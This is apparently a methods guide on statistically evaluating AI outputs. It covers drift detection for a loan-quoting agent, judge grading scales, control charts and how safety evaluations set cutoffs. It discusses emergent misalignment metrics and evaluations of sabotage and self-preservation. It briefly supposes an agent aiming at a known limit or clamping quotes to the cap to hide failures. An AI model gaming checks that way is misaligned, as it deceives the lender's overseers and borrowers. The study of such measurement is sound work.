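If a vendor will say only whether an output exceeds a limit that an AI evaluator supplies, she can choose a limit below the cap to detect drift with fewer outputs. For example, the share of the loan agent's quotes above 11% rises from 10.6% to 22.7% after the update, and she needs about 145 quotes from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With the 12% cap as the limit, she would need about 815 from each version.

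A quote of 11.3% is above the stricter 11% limit but breaks no rule, so the reviewer shouldn't report quotes like it as failures. She should also keep the stricter limit out of the agent's instructions, because an agent that knows about it may start aiming for it. The method is mainly for detecting drift in the quotes. Estimating the share above 12% from the share above 11% requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

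### Estimating the share past a limit

Under the same assumption, an evaluator who has all the amounts can estimate a failure rate more precisely than by counting failures. Peacock, Sauzet and colleagues proposed this method for medicine in *Dichotomising continuous data while retaining statistical power using a distributional approach* (2012), and recommended reporting the averages and the proportions together.

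For normally distributed amounts, the calculation is short:

1. Calculate each version's average m and standard deviation s.
2. Estimate each version's share above the limit c as the area of the normal curve beyond (c − m)/s.
3. Subtract one share from the other.
4. Calculate the standard error of the difference. With n outputs per version and the same spread in both, it is about (s/√n) × √(f₁² + f₂²), where f₁ and f₂ are the heights of the two fitted curves at the limit.

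Suppose the lender has 300 quotes from each version, with about 2 failures before the update and 7 after. Counting failures gives a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the failure rate, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 3.6. Fitting normal curves to the same quotes gives about the same rise, with an interval from 1.0 to 2.3. That interval is somewhat too narrow, because the formula treats the spread as known. If the evaluator estimates the spread separately for each version and allows for the uncertainty in those estimates, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 2.8, which still excludes zero.

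Chis Ster and colleagues found a comparable gain in precision in a small asthma trial. Haemoglobin was abnormally low in 4 of 62 patients on placebo and 8 of 66 on the drug, and a standard test on those counts gave a p-value of 0.37. Estimating the gap directly from the counts gave 6 percentage points, with an interval from −4 to 16. Estimating it from the whole distribution of haemoglobin values also gave 6 points, but with an interval from 3 to 9.

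The method can produce an estimate when neither group has any abnormal results, as happened with one liver enzyme in that trial. Such an estimate comes entirely from the shape of the fitted curve. Chis Ster and colleagues warn that departures from normality matter most in the tails and that the standard error may be too small there.

The normal curve can greatly underestimate the share of quotes above a limit when the distribution has heavy tails. Suppose the loan quotes follow Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the heavy-tailed distribution from the comparison of tests, with the same average and standard deviation as before. The share above 12% is then 1.1%, but the normal curve gives 0.6%. For a limit of 13.2%, four standard deviations above the average, the true share is about 0.3% and the normal curve gives 0.003%, about a hundredth of the true share. The normal curve can also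 overestimate the share. If an agent lowers every quote above the 12% cap to exactly 12%, it has no failures, but the average and spread of its quotes barely change, so the formula still gives about 0.6%.

The estimate can be partly checked by comparing the curve with the counts at less extreme values. Under the normal curve, about 32 in 300 of the original agent's quotes should be above 11% and 9 above 11.5%. If the log has 20 above 11.5%, the estimate at 12% isn't trustworthy. Even if the counts match, the curve may be wrong at more extreme values, so the method is better for detecting a change in the failure rate than for certifying that the rate is below a legal maximum. Certification requires counting actual failures in a large enough sample.

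### Should a model judge give pass or fail?

When the system produces no amount, the evaluator may need a score from a judge. There is a reasonable case for asking the judge only for pass or fail, because the instructions then have to define only one boundary. Instructions for a scale from 0 to 10 should explain how a 6 differs from a 7, but they usually don't.

Agreement between language-model judges and people also looks better with fewer grades. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts and three language models check research reports against detailed criteria. They measured how well the models agreed with the experts using the macro F1 score, which is averaged over the categories and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The score was 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades ("satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied") and 0.72 to 0.76 with two. They conclude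 that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good answers from bad.

But the two-grade figures come from merging "partially" into "not satisfied", which erases every disagreement between those two grades. With equally common categories, even a random guesser's score would rise from 0.33 to 0.50, so the comparison can't show that judges decide better when asked a yes-or-no question. The wording of the criteria had an effect of similar size. When a language model rewrote and expanded them, agreement on two grades fell by about 20 points.

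A stronger argument against numerical grades is that they can suggest more precision than they have. *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) had three judges score 15,406 answers in five formats and found that a scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) asked judges to rate the same answers ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating for that answer.

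The range of the scale can affect the result too. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed only the range and converted all the scores to a 100-point scale. In 14.2% of cases, the score differed by more than 10 points from the one on a 0–5 scale, though some of that may be ordinary noise between runs. On the 0–5 scale, the judge gave the top mark 78.9% of the time, so it used the scale almost as a pass/fail test. On a range from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was 7.0, which converts to only 80 points.

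A clearer instruction fixed part of this problem without removing any grades. When Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum grade to a fully correct or excellent answer, the share of large discrepancies for the odd range fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on one set of mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended requests.

A coarser range isn't always better. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with twelve human raters on three ranges. Agreement, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 for 0–5, 0.805 for 0–10 and 0.840 for 0–100. All three ranges allowed fractions, so the study tested the effect of changing the scale's endpoints. It didn't test pass/fail grading.

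Pass/fail verdicts often don't single out a best answer. In Gondara and colleagues' data, they left several answers tied for first place in 77–78% of prompts, so the choice among them was usually random. Pass/fail still scored highest of the formats on one common measure of rank agreement, because that measure discounts ties, but it scored lowest on a version that doesn't. Claims that binary judges "agree better" can therefore depend on the statistic used.

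The practical benefit of finer scores is less certain. Gondara and colleagues trained 66 models on the selected answers and couldn't detect any difference between formats. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) used judges to reward models during training, and ratings from 0 to 10 beat true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. If the two formats were equally good, ratings would do at least that well by chance more than a fifth of the time. With one of the judges, ratings won seven of eight comparisons, which is stronger evidence.

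Neither numerical scores nor pass/fail grades correct for a lenient judge. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour et al., 2026) compared seven model judges with human experts on more than 1,300 university-level proofs. Counting a score of 0.9 or more as a pass, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Llama's average score was also too high, at 0.901 against the experts' 0.795. The same pattern of leniency persisted when the judges had to give a strict pass or fail instead. The remedy is to measure the judge against a set of human-graded examples.

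Overall, the evidence supports using a few grades, each with a written description, and pass or fail for yes-or-no criteria. If the judge's software provides the probability of each possible score, an average weighted by those probabilities keeps more information than the most likely score alone. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that two answers can get the same score even though the judge's probabilities for them differ. For example, a judge might put 60% on a score of 4 for both answers, with the other 40% on 5 for one and on 3 for the other. Both get a 4, but their weighted averages are 4.4 and 3.6.

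Few of the reasons for asking a judge to grade in categories apply to an amount that the system has already produced. Recording a rate of 10.4% as "pass" can't make the judge's instructions clearer, because no judge is involved. The decimals may make the rate look more reproducible than it is, but repeated runs will measure its variation in percentage points. A judge model is needed only to find the number in a long reply or to decide what range would have been reasonable. The log should then keep the judge's answer in a separate column from the amount.

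## Detecting drift after an update or in deployment

An evaluator who has logged the amounts can look for drift before an update goes live by running both versions on the same cases, and afterwards by tracking the live outputs from day to day. Either way, she first needs to know how much the outputs vary when nobody has changed anything.

### Measuring the noise floor

In *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a public benchmark's financial research agent seven times on the same 18 questions. A model judge checked each run's answers against 149 criteria. The runs passed between 105 and 123 criteria, a range of 12 percentage points, and 15 to 28 criteria changed between pass and fail from one run to the next.

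The seven scores have a standard deviation of about 6.4 criteria, so two single runs must differ by about 18 criteria (1.96 × 6.4 × √2) before the difference can be distinguished from noise. Yet the optimization program that Galeone and colleagues tested would by default keep any change that raised the pass rate by one point, or about 1.5 criteria, in a single run. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain that small on these questions would require nearly 300 runs of each version.

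They also recorded the agent's running cost, which is an amount but not one the agent recommended to anyone. The total costs of the third and fourth runs differed by less than 1%, but individual questions cost between 0.16 and 2.52 times as much in the fourth run as in the third. Someone who saw a question's cost rise to two and a half times its previous level after an update would probably blame the update.

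Galeone and colleagues used the variation between identical runs to set a decision rule before they opened a separate set of nine test questions. Between consecutive identical runs, total cost had fallen to as little as 0.83 times the earlier figure, so they would count a saving as real only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the cost ratio was below 0.83. One modified agent passed, costing 0.34 times as much as the original (interval 0.22 to 0.58). Another had gained 14 points of accuracy on the original 18 questions but gained only 1.5 points on the test questions (interval −5.3 to +7.2). Nine questions and one agent are too few to estimate how often gains disappear like this, but any evaluator can copy the procedure.

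For the loan agent, the evaluator could run the old version twice on the same 100 applications. Suppose repeated quotes for one application have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The difference between the two runs' averages has a standard error of 0.3 × √2 ÷ √100, or about 0.04 points, so a difference of up to about 0.08 points is ordinary noise. This assumes each quote varies independently. If something about the provider's servers shifts all the quotes in a run together, adding applications won't average out the shift, so she should spread several runs over different days.

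A model can answer the same prompt differently even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) repeated identical prompts at that setting and found that the number of distinct answers was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for a small Llama model. This measure counts any change in wording as a different answer, so it doesn't show how much a rate or a dose would change.

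### Replaying cases before release

Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, compared two versions of software that reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump. They had rewritten the dosing algorithm of Trio, an open-source system, in a new programming language and fixed bugs along the way. The algorithm is conventional code, not a language model, so it should give the same output whenever it gets the same input, and almost any mismatch between versions is a real difference. They made the comparison in three ways:

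1. From March to December 2025, both versions ran on the same live inputs from eight users, 736,480 times in all. Only the old version controlled the pumps. Whenever two outputs differed by more than a preset tolerance, the system saved the inputs.
2. The researchers took the 100 largest mismatches in each of two calculations, the insulin still active in the body and the user's sensitivity to insulin. They simulated the next 24 hours under each version, using 20 glucose patterns from real users for each mismatch.
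3. They ran both versions on 30 virtual patients with identical meals and sensor noise.

In the live comparison, the versions disagreed on active insulin in 0.43% of runs, on sensitivity in 1.22% and on the final dosing decision in 0.07%. In 95 cases their values for active insulin had opposite signs, so one version calculated an excess of insulin and the other a shortage.

One bug caused 99.7% of the differences in active insulin. The old version sometimes lost records of what the pump had done. In one replayed case, the lost record was a command to stop the background insulin, so the old version counted insulin that the pump never delivered. This biased its later estimates of the user's insulin sensitivity, and the old version eventually gave an extra half unit without crashing or showing a warning. The new version correctly left out that half unit.

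In another case, a difference of less than 1 mg/dL in an intermediate value led the two versions to base their forecasts on different points in the recent glucose record. One predicted a glucose level of 140 mg/dL, while the other predicted 223 and gave more insulin. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a tiny change early in a calculation will have only a tiny effect on the dose.

Screven and colleagues judged equivalence by the glucose levels the doses would produce. They required at least 99% of paired glucose values to fall in zones A and B of the Parkes error grid, which sorts differences between two readings by clinical risk. Both the replay and the virtual patients met this standard. For the virtual patients, Screven and colleagues also allowed a change of at most 10 points in an index of overall glucose risk, a limit they acknowledge has no precedent. The index went from 23.9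 to 23.5.

The zones are categories too, so an update that raised everyone's glucose slightly could leave every pair in zone A. The risk index would help reveal this in the virtual patients, but the replay used only the zones. The live comparison saved only mismatches above the tolerance, so it would have missed a smaller bias in one direction.

Even a correct fix can do harm when people have adapted to the error. If the old software underestimates the effect of insulin, users adjust their settings to compensate, and after the fix those settings can cause an overdose. Screven and colleagues therefore corrected calculations that have a right answer, such as active insulin, but mostly kept the old behaviour of adaptive estimates, planning to change it gradually later. If a lender's staff have learned to subtract half a point from the agent's quotes, correcting the quotes could cause the same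 problem, and replaying old applications wouldn't reveal it.

Replay is harder with language models, because the same version can also handle the same case differently each time. In *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026), two recent models handled invented banking cases three times each. Their final decisions agreed across runs 94–95% of the time, but the sequence of tools they used, including inputs and results, agreed only 45–52% of the time. In one case, a model used the same four tools in the same order and always chose to escalate, but a different search term in one run meant it found no record of similar past cases. Such differences may or may not matter. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which describes a similar replay system, notes that its experiments don't measure whether a changed path does any harm.

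### What a fixed tolerance misses

A common way to compare numbers is to accept any pair that differs by less than a fixed percentage. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) test models on financial tasks with a tolerance of 5%, which they say reflects what auditors treat as material. In one task, a model writes a database query, and the resulting sums must be within 5% of known totals. They ran five models 16 times per condition and mainly reported how often the outputs were identical. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while the largest did so in 12.5% of runs. Sixteen identical runs are still compatible with a true rate of identical outputs of about 81%, and they acknowledge that their test may miss subtle variation.

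Their published formula for comparing numbers also leaves the scale unclear. It checks whether the absolute difference between two values exceeds 0.05, without giving a unit for that tolerance or dividing by either value. Taken literally, it would flag a $1 difference between two million-dollar totals. It would also flag a change in an interest rate from 10% to 14%, but not the same change written as 0.10 to 0.14.

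A correctly calculated 5% tolerance would still pass nearly all of the loan agent's new quotes. On a quote of 10.0%, it allows a change of 0.5 percentage points, and the update adds 0.4 points. Quotes that were below 8.0% before the update would fail, but they are less than 1% of the total. An evaluator would see over 99% of quotes "within tolerance" even though every borrower pays more.

The size of the individual changes alone can't distinguish drift from harmless noise. If 1,000 equal amounts each move by 4%, half up and half down at random, the total typically changes by about 0.13%. If they all move up, the total changes by the full 4%. The evaluator can detect the second pattern by counting how many amounts rose and how many fell. With 25 applications and noise that is equally likely to raise or lower each quote, 20 or more will move the same way only about four times in 1,000. The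 average signed change is more useful than the count because it also gives the size of the shift.

Small shifts can also accumulate over several updates. If each of five updates raises rates by 4% and the evaluator compares each version only with the one before it, all five fall within the tolerance, but a 10.0% rate has become 12.2%. She should therefore compare every new version with the saved outputs of one approved version, and replace that reference only by an explicit decision. The tolerance is still useful for catching a single badly wrong output, which an average over many cases might hide.

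### Control charts

Once an update is live, the evaluator must decide when a change in the stream of outputs is large enough to investigate. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what can change after release, including the prompts, the users, the documents a system retrieves and the model itself. Factories have long used control charts for this kind of problem. Walter Shewhart introduced these charts in 1924. A control chart plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when a point falls outside limits calculated from a stable period. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes the use of control charts for medical AI.

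Suppose the loan agent handles 25 comparable applications a day. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the daily average has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √25, or 0.16. The usual limits are three standard errors either side of the old average, or 9.52% to 10.48%. After the update, the daily averages centre on 10.4% and about 31% of them exceed the upper limit, so the chart takes about 3 days on average to raise an alarm. If the underlying average doesn't change, the chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 days.

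| Alarm rule | Average days to detect the update | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily average outside 9.52–10.48% | 3 | 370 |
| Three or more failures in a day | 54 | about 2,000 |
| Two or more failures in a day | 9 | 95 |

With only pass/fail verdicts, the chart's alarm threshold has to be a whole number, so the evaluator must choose between two, which often gives false alarms, and three, which is slow to detect drift. About 1,350 borrowers would get the higher quotes in 54 days, compared with about 80 in 3 days.

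The standard limit for counts, the average plus three standard deviations, is 1.3 failures a day here, so it gives the rule that raises an alarm at two. The formula assumes a normal distribution, which fits counts of rare failures poorly. The online textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives an example with an average of two defects, where the formula produces a false alarm about once every 60 samples. In both cases the lower limit is below zero, so a single day's count can never signal an improvement.

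If the provider allows it, the evaluator can send the same 25 test applications every day, so that differences between applicants don't add to the day-to-day variation. If repeated quotes vary by 0.3 points, as assumed earlier, the standard error falls to 0.06 and the update would almost certainly trigger an alarm on the first day. The fixed set can't reveal a change that affects only other kinds of applicant, so she still needs a chart of the live quotes.

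### CUSUM and EWMA charts

A Shewhart chart uses each day's data separately, so it is slow to detect a small, lasting shift. Two other charts combine evidence across days.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart adds up how far each day's average is from its target, after subtracting a small allowance. If x is the day's average, μ the target and σ the standard error, then y = (x − μ) ÷ σ, and the chart tracks two totals that both start at zero:

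upward total = max(0, previous upward total + y − k)

downward total = max(0, previous downward total − y − k)

The allowance k, measured in standard errors, is usually half the shift that the evaluator wants to detect quickly. She investigates when either total exceeds a threshold h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives the newest day a weight of λ and reduces the weight of older days step by step:

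z = λx + (1 − λ) × previous z

The EWMA starts at the target, and after the first few days its limits settle at μ ± Lσ√(λ/(2 − λ)). With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the chart gives false alarms about as often as the CUSUM. For the loan agent, the limits are 9.843% and 10.157%.

Suppose an update raises the agent's average by only 0.16 points, or one standard error, and the next eight days look like this:

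| Day | Average rate | Upward CUSUM total | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.08% | 0.0 | 10.016% |
| 2 | 10.24% | 1.0 | 10.061% |
| 3 | 10.32% | 2.5 | 10.113% |
| 4 | 10.16% | 3.0 | 10.122% |
| 5 | 10.00% | 2.5 | 10.098% |
| 6 | 10.32% | 4.0 | 10.142% |
| 7 | 10.24% | 5.0 | 10.162% |
| 8 | 10.16% | 5.5 | 10.161% |

No daily average comes near the Shewhart limit of 10.48%. The EWMA passes its limit on day 7 and the CUSUM on day 8. The textbook chapter's average delays, converted here to the loan agent's rates, show how the charts compare for shifts of different sizes.

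| Rise in the average rate (points) | Shewhart chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (days between false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.08 | 155 days | 38 days | 40 days |
| 0.16 | 44 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 0.32 | 6.3 days | 4.0 days | 3.7 days |
| 0.48 | 2.0 days | 2.6 days | 2.4 days |

A CUSUM of daily averages takes 3.1 days to detect the original 0.4-point rise, hardly better than the Shewhart chart's 3.2, but it detects smaller shifts sooner than the Shewhart chart does. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, found little practical difference between CUSUM and EWMA and suggested that an organisation use whichever it already knows. They also suggested adding wide Shewhart limits to an EWMA, so that one chart can catch both a slow drift and a sudden jump.

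Drift is more likely just after an update, so the evaluator may want a more sensitive chart for the first few days. She can start both CUSUM totals at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard error from 10.4 to 6.4 days and makes false alarms only slightly more common.

These published figures are in plotted points, not days. If she applies the same CUSUM settings to individual quotes, she will get a false alarm about every 465 quotes, or 19 days. Setting k to 0.25 and h to about 14 brings false alarms back to about one a year, and the chart then detects the 0.4-point rise after about 54 quotes, or just over two days.

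CUSUM charts can also track failures. For the loan agent, a simple version adds three points for each failure and subtracts one point a day, but the total never goes below zero. With an alarm at nine points, it detects the update in about 12 days and gives a false alarm about every 490 days. That is much better than waiting for three failures in one day, but it takes about four times as long as charting the rates.

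A single misplaced decimal point can set off an alarm on any chart of averages. Lucas and Saccucci describe a rule that leaves a single extreme value out of the EWMA but raises an alarm if two occur in a row. They don't recommend using the rule routinely, because extreme values are a sign of a problem that someone should fix.

### Watching many amounts at once

If an evaluator tracks 20 amounts, with one chart for each amount's average and another for its spread, she has 40 charts. If each chart gives a false alarm every 370 days, she will get a false alarm about every 9 days. People who investigate that many false alarms soon stop taking alarms seriously.

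Widening the limits on the Shewhart charts from three standard errors to four would bring the whole set back to about one false alarm a year, but a chart would then take about 15 days to detect the loan agent's rise instead of 3. Raising a CUSUM's threshold from 5 to about 8.5 would give the same false alarm rate, and the CUSUM would still detect the rise in about 5 days because a lasting shift keeps adding to its total. When there are many amounts to watch, this faster detection is a stronger reason to use CUSUM than its small advantage on any single chart.

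The limits depend on an estimated spread, and a short baseline period may make that estimate too low. If it is 10% too low, the three-standard-error limits are really at 2.7 standard errors, and each chart gives a false alarm about every 144 days. The textbook chapter recommends widening the limits to allow for this, and says this delays detection only slightly. Amounts that depend on each other, such as a loan's rate and its monthly payment, tend to raise alarms together, so five alarms on one morning may have a single cause.

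### After an alarm

The evaluator should first find out when the change began. A CUSUM gives a rough answer, because the shift probably started around the time its total last left zero. In the eight-day example that was day 2, and the average since then is 10.21%. This overestimates the true average of 10.16%, as estimates made at the moment of an alarm tend to, but the date tells her which updates, prompt edits and data changes to look at. She can then work through the possible explanations:

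1. Check the mix of cases. Suppose safer applicants pay 9.5% on average and riskier ones 11.0%. If the share of riskier applicants rises from a third to 60%, the overall average rises from 10.0% to 10.4% though the agent treats everyone as before. Averaging the new rates for each group with the old shares removes this effect. Rerunning stored applications is an even better check, because their mix can't change.
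2. Check units and parsing. A shift by a factor of exactly 2, 12 or 100 suggests a change of unit. Missing values are harder to notice. Khatchadourian found that an older version of the DFAH software could replace an unreadable answer with a default decision without recording that it had done so. If a lender's software did the same with a default rate of 10.0%, and a fifth of the updated agent's quotes became unreadable, the average would show a rise of 0.32 points instead of 0.4.
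3. Check the record itself. Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call from every record of 48 runs, and the agreement between repeated runs remained perfect. A log that always omits the same thing looks perfectly stable, so she should compare some entries with what the lender's own systems received.
4. Look at the direction and spread of the changes. If every quote rises by 0.4 points, the standard deviation stays at 0.8. If a fifth of applicants pay 2 points more and the rest pay the same, the average also rises by 0.4, but the standard deviation grows to about 1.1. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) uses a similar increase in spread to detect drift that affects only some kinds of case.
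5. Compare subgroups, starting with those that the lender named before the alarm. A search through hundreds of possible groups will find some that moved by chance, so she should confirm any surprising result on new cases.

If the old version is still available, the quickest way to tell a change in the agent from a change in its surroundings is to run both versions on the same applications. If only the new version quotes rates that are higher by more than the margin, the lender can go back to the old one while someone looks for the cause.

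## Checking how a safety evaluation turns measurements into verdicts

The lender's evaluator can rerun her agent and look at the quotes. Someone who reads a published safety evaluation often gets only a rate or a verdict, and has to work back to the measurements behind it. Six questions help:

1. What did the evaluators measure before they sorted the results? Look for a score, a time or a ratio, and its unit.
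2. Where is the cutoff, and on which side does a result exactly at the cutoff fall?
3. Who chose it and why, and had they already seen the results?
4. How many results lie near it, where a small shift would change their category?
5. Are the raw values public, or at least the share of results in each of several bands?
6. Does the conclusion hold at another reasonable cutoff, in size as well as direction?

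A poor answer to one of these doesn't mean that the cutoff hid something, only that a reader can't tell.

### Judge scores and misalignment rates

Training a language model on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and most of them measure it with a protocol that Betley and colleagues introduced in 2025. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes the steps. GPT-4o scores each answer twice from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. The researchers drop refusals, answers that are only code, and answers with a coherence score below 50. They count each remaining answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30.

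According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the judge can score nonsense as harmful, so without a coherence cutoff, a model that only became less fluent would look more misaligned. The exact cutoff made no difference for that study's main misaligned model. Its least coherent answer out of 2,100 scored 70, so any cutoff up to 70 would have kept them all.

Excluding answers that fall below the coherence minimum shrinks the denominator of the misalignment rate. *Position* (2026) reports an experiment in which two models were trained on different sets of unusual but harmless preferences, and each gave 1,200 answers. The first model gave 918 coherent answers, of which 54 were misaligned (5.88%). The second gave 1,039, of which 47 were misaligned (4.52%). As shares of all 1,200 answers, the rates are 4.50% and 3.92%, and the gap between the models shrinks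 from 1.4 percentage points to 0.6. Either denominator is defensible, but readers need the counts to see how much of the gap comes from differences in coherence.

Later studies have mostly kept the cutoffs of 30 and 50. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) adopts them as established by earlier work. This makes it harder to hunt for a favourable cutoff, and it makes studies easier to compare. The category still differs from one study to another:

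- *Conditional misalignment* (2026) raises the coherence cutoff to 99 in one variant, and in some experiments it also drops answers that are code or recipes.
- *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer only if it is also outside the subject of the training data. Bad financial advice from a model trained on bad financial advice doesn't qualify.
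- The judge in *Position* is GPT-4o mini, not GPT-4o, and its score is an average weighted by the probabilities of the possible scores.

The judge's instructions also affect whether a cutoff has a clear meaning. In the prompt that *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces, a coherence score of 50 means that the answer "kind of makes sense" but rambles, so a reader can tell what a cutoff there means. The alignment prompt in *Semantic Containment* defines only 0 and 100, so a reader can't tell how a 29 differs from a 31.

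Some researchers add a second cutoff, on the rate itself. *Trait-space Monitoring* calls a saved version of a model "dangerous" if more than 6% of its answers are misaligned. The paper puts the noise floor for 72 answers at about 1.4% and the start of noticeable misalignment at about 8%. With 72 answers, one misaligned answer reaches the noise floor, five exceed the 6% cutoff, and six reach about 8%. Five out of 72 is 6.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 15%, so a single test can't reliably show which side of the cutoff a model is on.

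The choice of 6% is unusually well documented. The researchers chose the cutoff using separate calibration data, where 5% scored slightly better on their main measure but 6% gave a much lower miss rate. Using separate data protects against tuning the cutoff to the final results. But because they based the choice on their monitor's performance, the definition of "dangerous" depends partly on what the monitor is good at catching, and not only on how much harm the answers could do.

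#### Moving the cutoff

Anyone with the raw scores can apply a new cutoff without running the judge again. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) does this for 75 training runs to check a finding that training models to answer consistently reduced emergent misalignment.

| An answer is misaligned if it scores below | Average change in the misalignment rate | Runs that agree on the direction |
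|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1.6 points | 74 of 75 |
| 40 | −6.7 points | 72 of 75 |

Misalignment still clearly falls when the cutoff changes, but the size of the drop more than quadruples. The paper's statement that the results don't depend on the cutoff is therefore true only of the direction of the effect.

The paper also infers that the training mainly removed borderline answers (those scoring between 20 and 40). These answers account for 5.1 of the 6.7 points. But if more answers scored near 40 than near 20 before training, raising every score by the same amount would produce the same pattern, just as the loan agent's pass rate depends on how many quotes are close to the cap. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing how many answers were in each band before and after training.

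*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) varies both cutoffs together, over a grid around 30 and 50, and checks whether models stay in the same order. This is a good test for a ranking, but it is less useful for someone who needs to know how often a model misbehaves, because every rate could double without changing the order.

The same benchmark divides each rise in misalignment by the largest rise possible from the starting rate. A model that goes from 2% to 12% scores 0.10, and one that goes from 50% to 60% scores 0.20, although both rose by 10 points. The paper also reports the original rates and the raw differences in percentage points.

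#### Anthropic's automated evaluations

Anthropic applies a similar cutoff in Bloom, a tool that writes test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, runs a model through them and has another model score the results. Its main published figure, the elicitation rate, is the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the presence of the behaviour. Anthropic compared 16 models on four behaviours, including sabotage and self-preservation. It used 100 runs for each test and repeated each test three times. The error bars show how much the repeats differed, which gives readers a rough idea of how large a difference could be noise.

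A single rate makes 16 models easy to compare, but it doesn't distinguish a 6 from a 1. Suppose one model scores 6 in every run, while another scores 10 in a tenth of its runs and 1 in the rest. The first has an elicitation rate of 0% and an average score of 6, while the second has a rate of 10% and an average of 1.9. The second is probably worse if the behaviour is sabotage, but the first may be worse if it is flattery. Bloom also calculates the average, so publishing it alongside the rate would take no extra runs.

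### Success, failure and METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, reports the length of the tasks that a model can handle. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then records whether the model succeeds and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model got about eight attempts at each task.

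METR's 50% horizon depends on two cutoffs. The first turns each attempt into a success or a failure. Some tasks produce a graded result, such as how fast a program runs, and someone has to decide what counts as success. An attempt that narrowly misses then counts the same as one that deletes the user's files. The second cutoff is the 50% success rate, which is a sensible place to measure because the curve is steepest there. But few people would hand work to an agent that fails half the time, so METR also gives an 80% horizon.

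The gap between the two horizons depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes this with a slope, β. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^β. At the 50% horizon those odds are 1 to 1, and at the 80% horizon they are 1 to 4, so the two horizons are ln 4 ÷ β doublings apart. For three models with the same 50% horizon, that gives:

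| Slope β | Odds of failure multiply, per doubling, by | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 4 hours | 22 minutes |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 4 hours | 48 minutes |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 4 hours | 92 minutes |

Two models can also rank in the opposite order at 80% than at 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a slope of 1.0 ranks below the first model in the table at 50%, but its 80% horizon is 69 minutes, three times that of the first model.

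A reader can make this check only if the evaluators publish results by task. For most benchmarks they publish only an overall percentage, and METR points out that nobody can recover both the horizon and the slope from that one number. METR therefore assumes a slope of about 0.6 for these benchmarks, the average in its own data. The assumption is reasonable, but it makes the 80% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, which hides any real difference in reliability between two models.

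Task coverage near the cutoff has been a weak point. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range that contained the time horizons of the best models of 2025. Each task accounts for about 7 percentage points of the success rate in that range, and attempting the same task eight times doesn't increase the number of tasks. The critic could count them because METR had released the task data.

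METR (2026) later enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the older models. Most of the new estimates fell within the earlier confidence intervals, though the trend changed slightly. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the set, its horizon estimate comes from extending the curve past the data. The same problem arises in estimating the share of loan quotes above 12% from quotes that are nearly all below it.

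### A trigger at twice the rate of progress

Company safety policies use cutoffs to commit the company to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold for AI that automates research. One way to meet it is "dramatic acceleration", which has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate.
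- The comparison is with both the rate it would expect and the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models, in each case without significant help from AI.
- Automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

"Double" means two years of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of training by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81, not 18.

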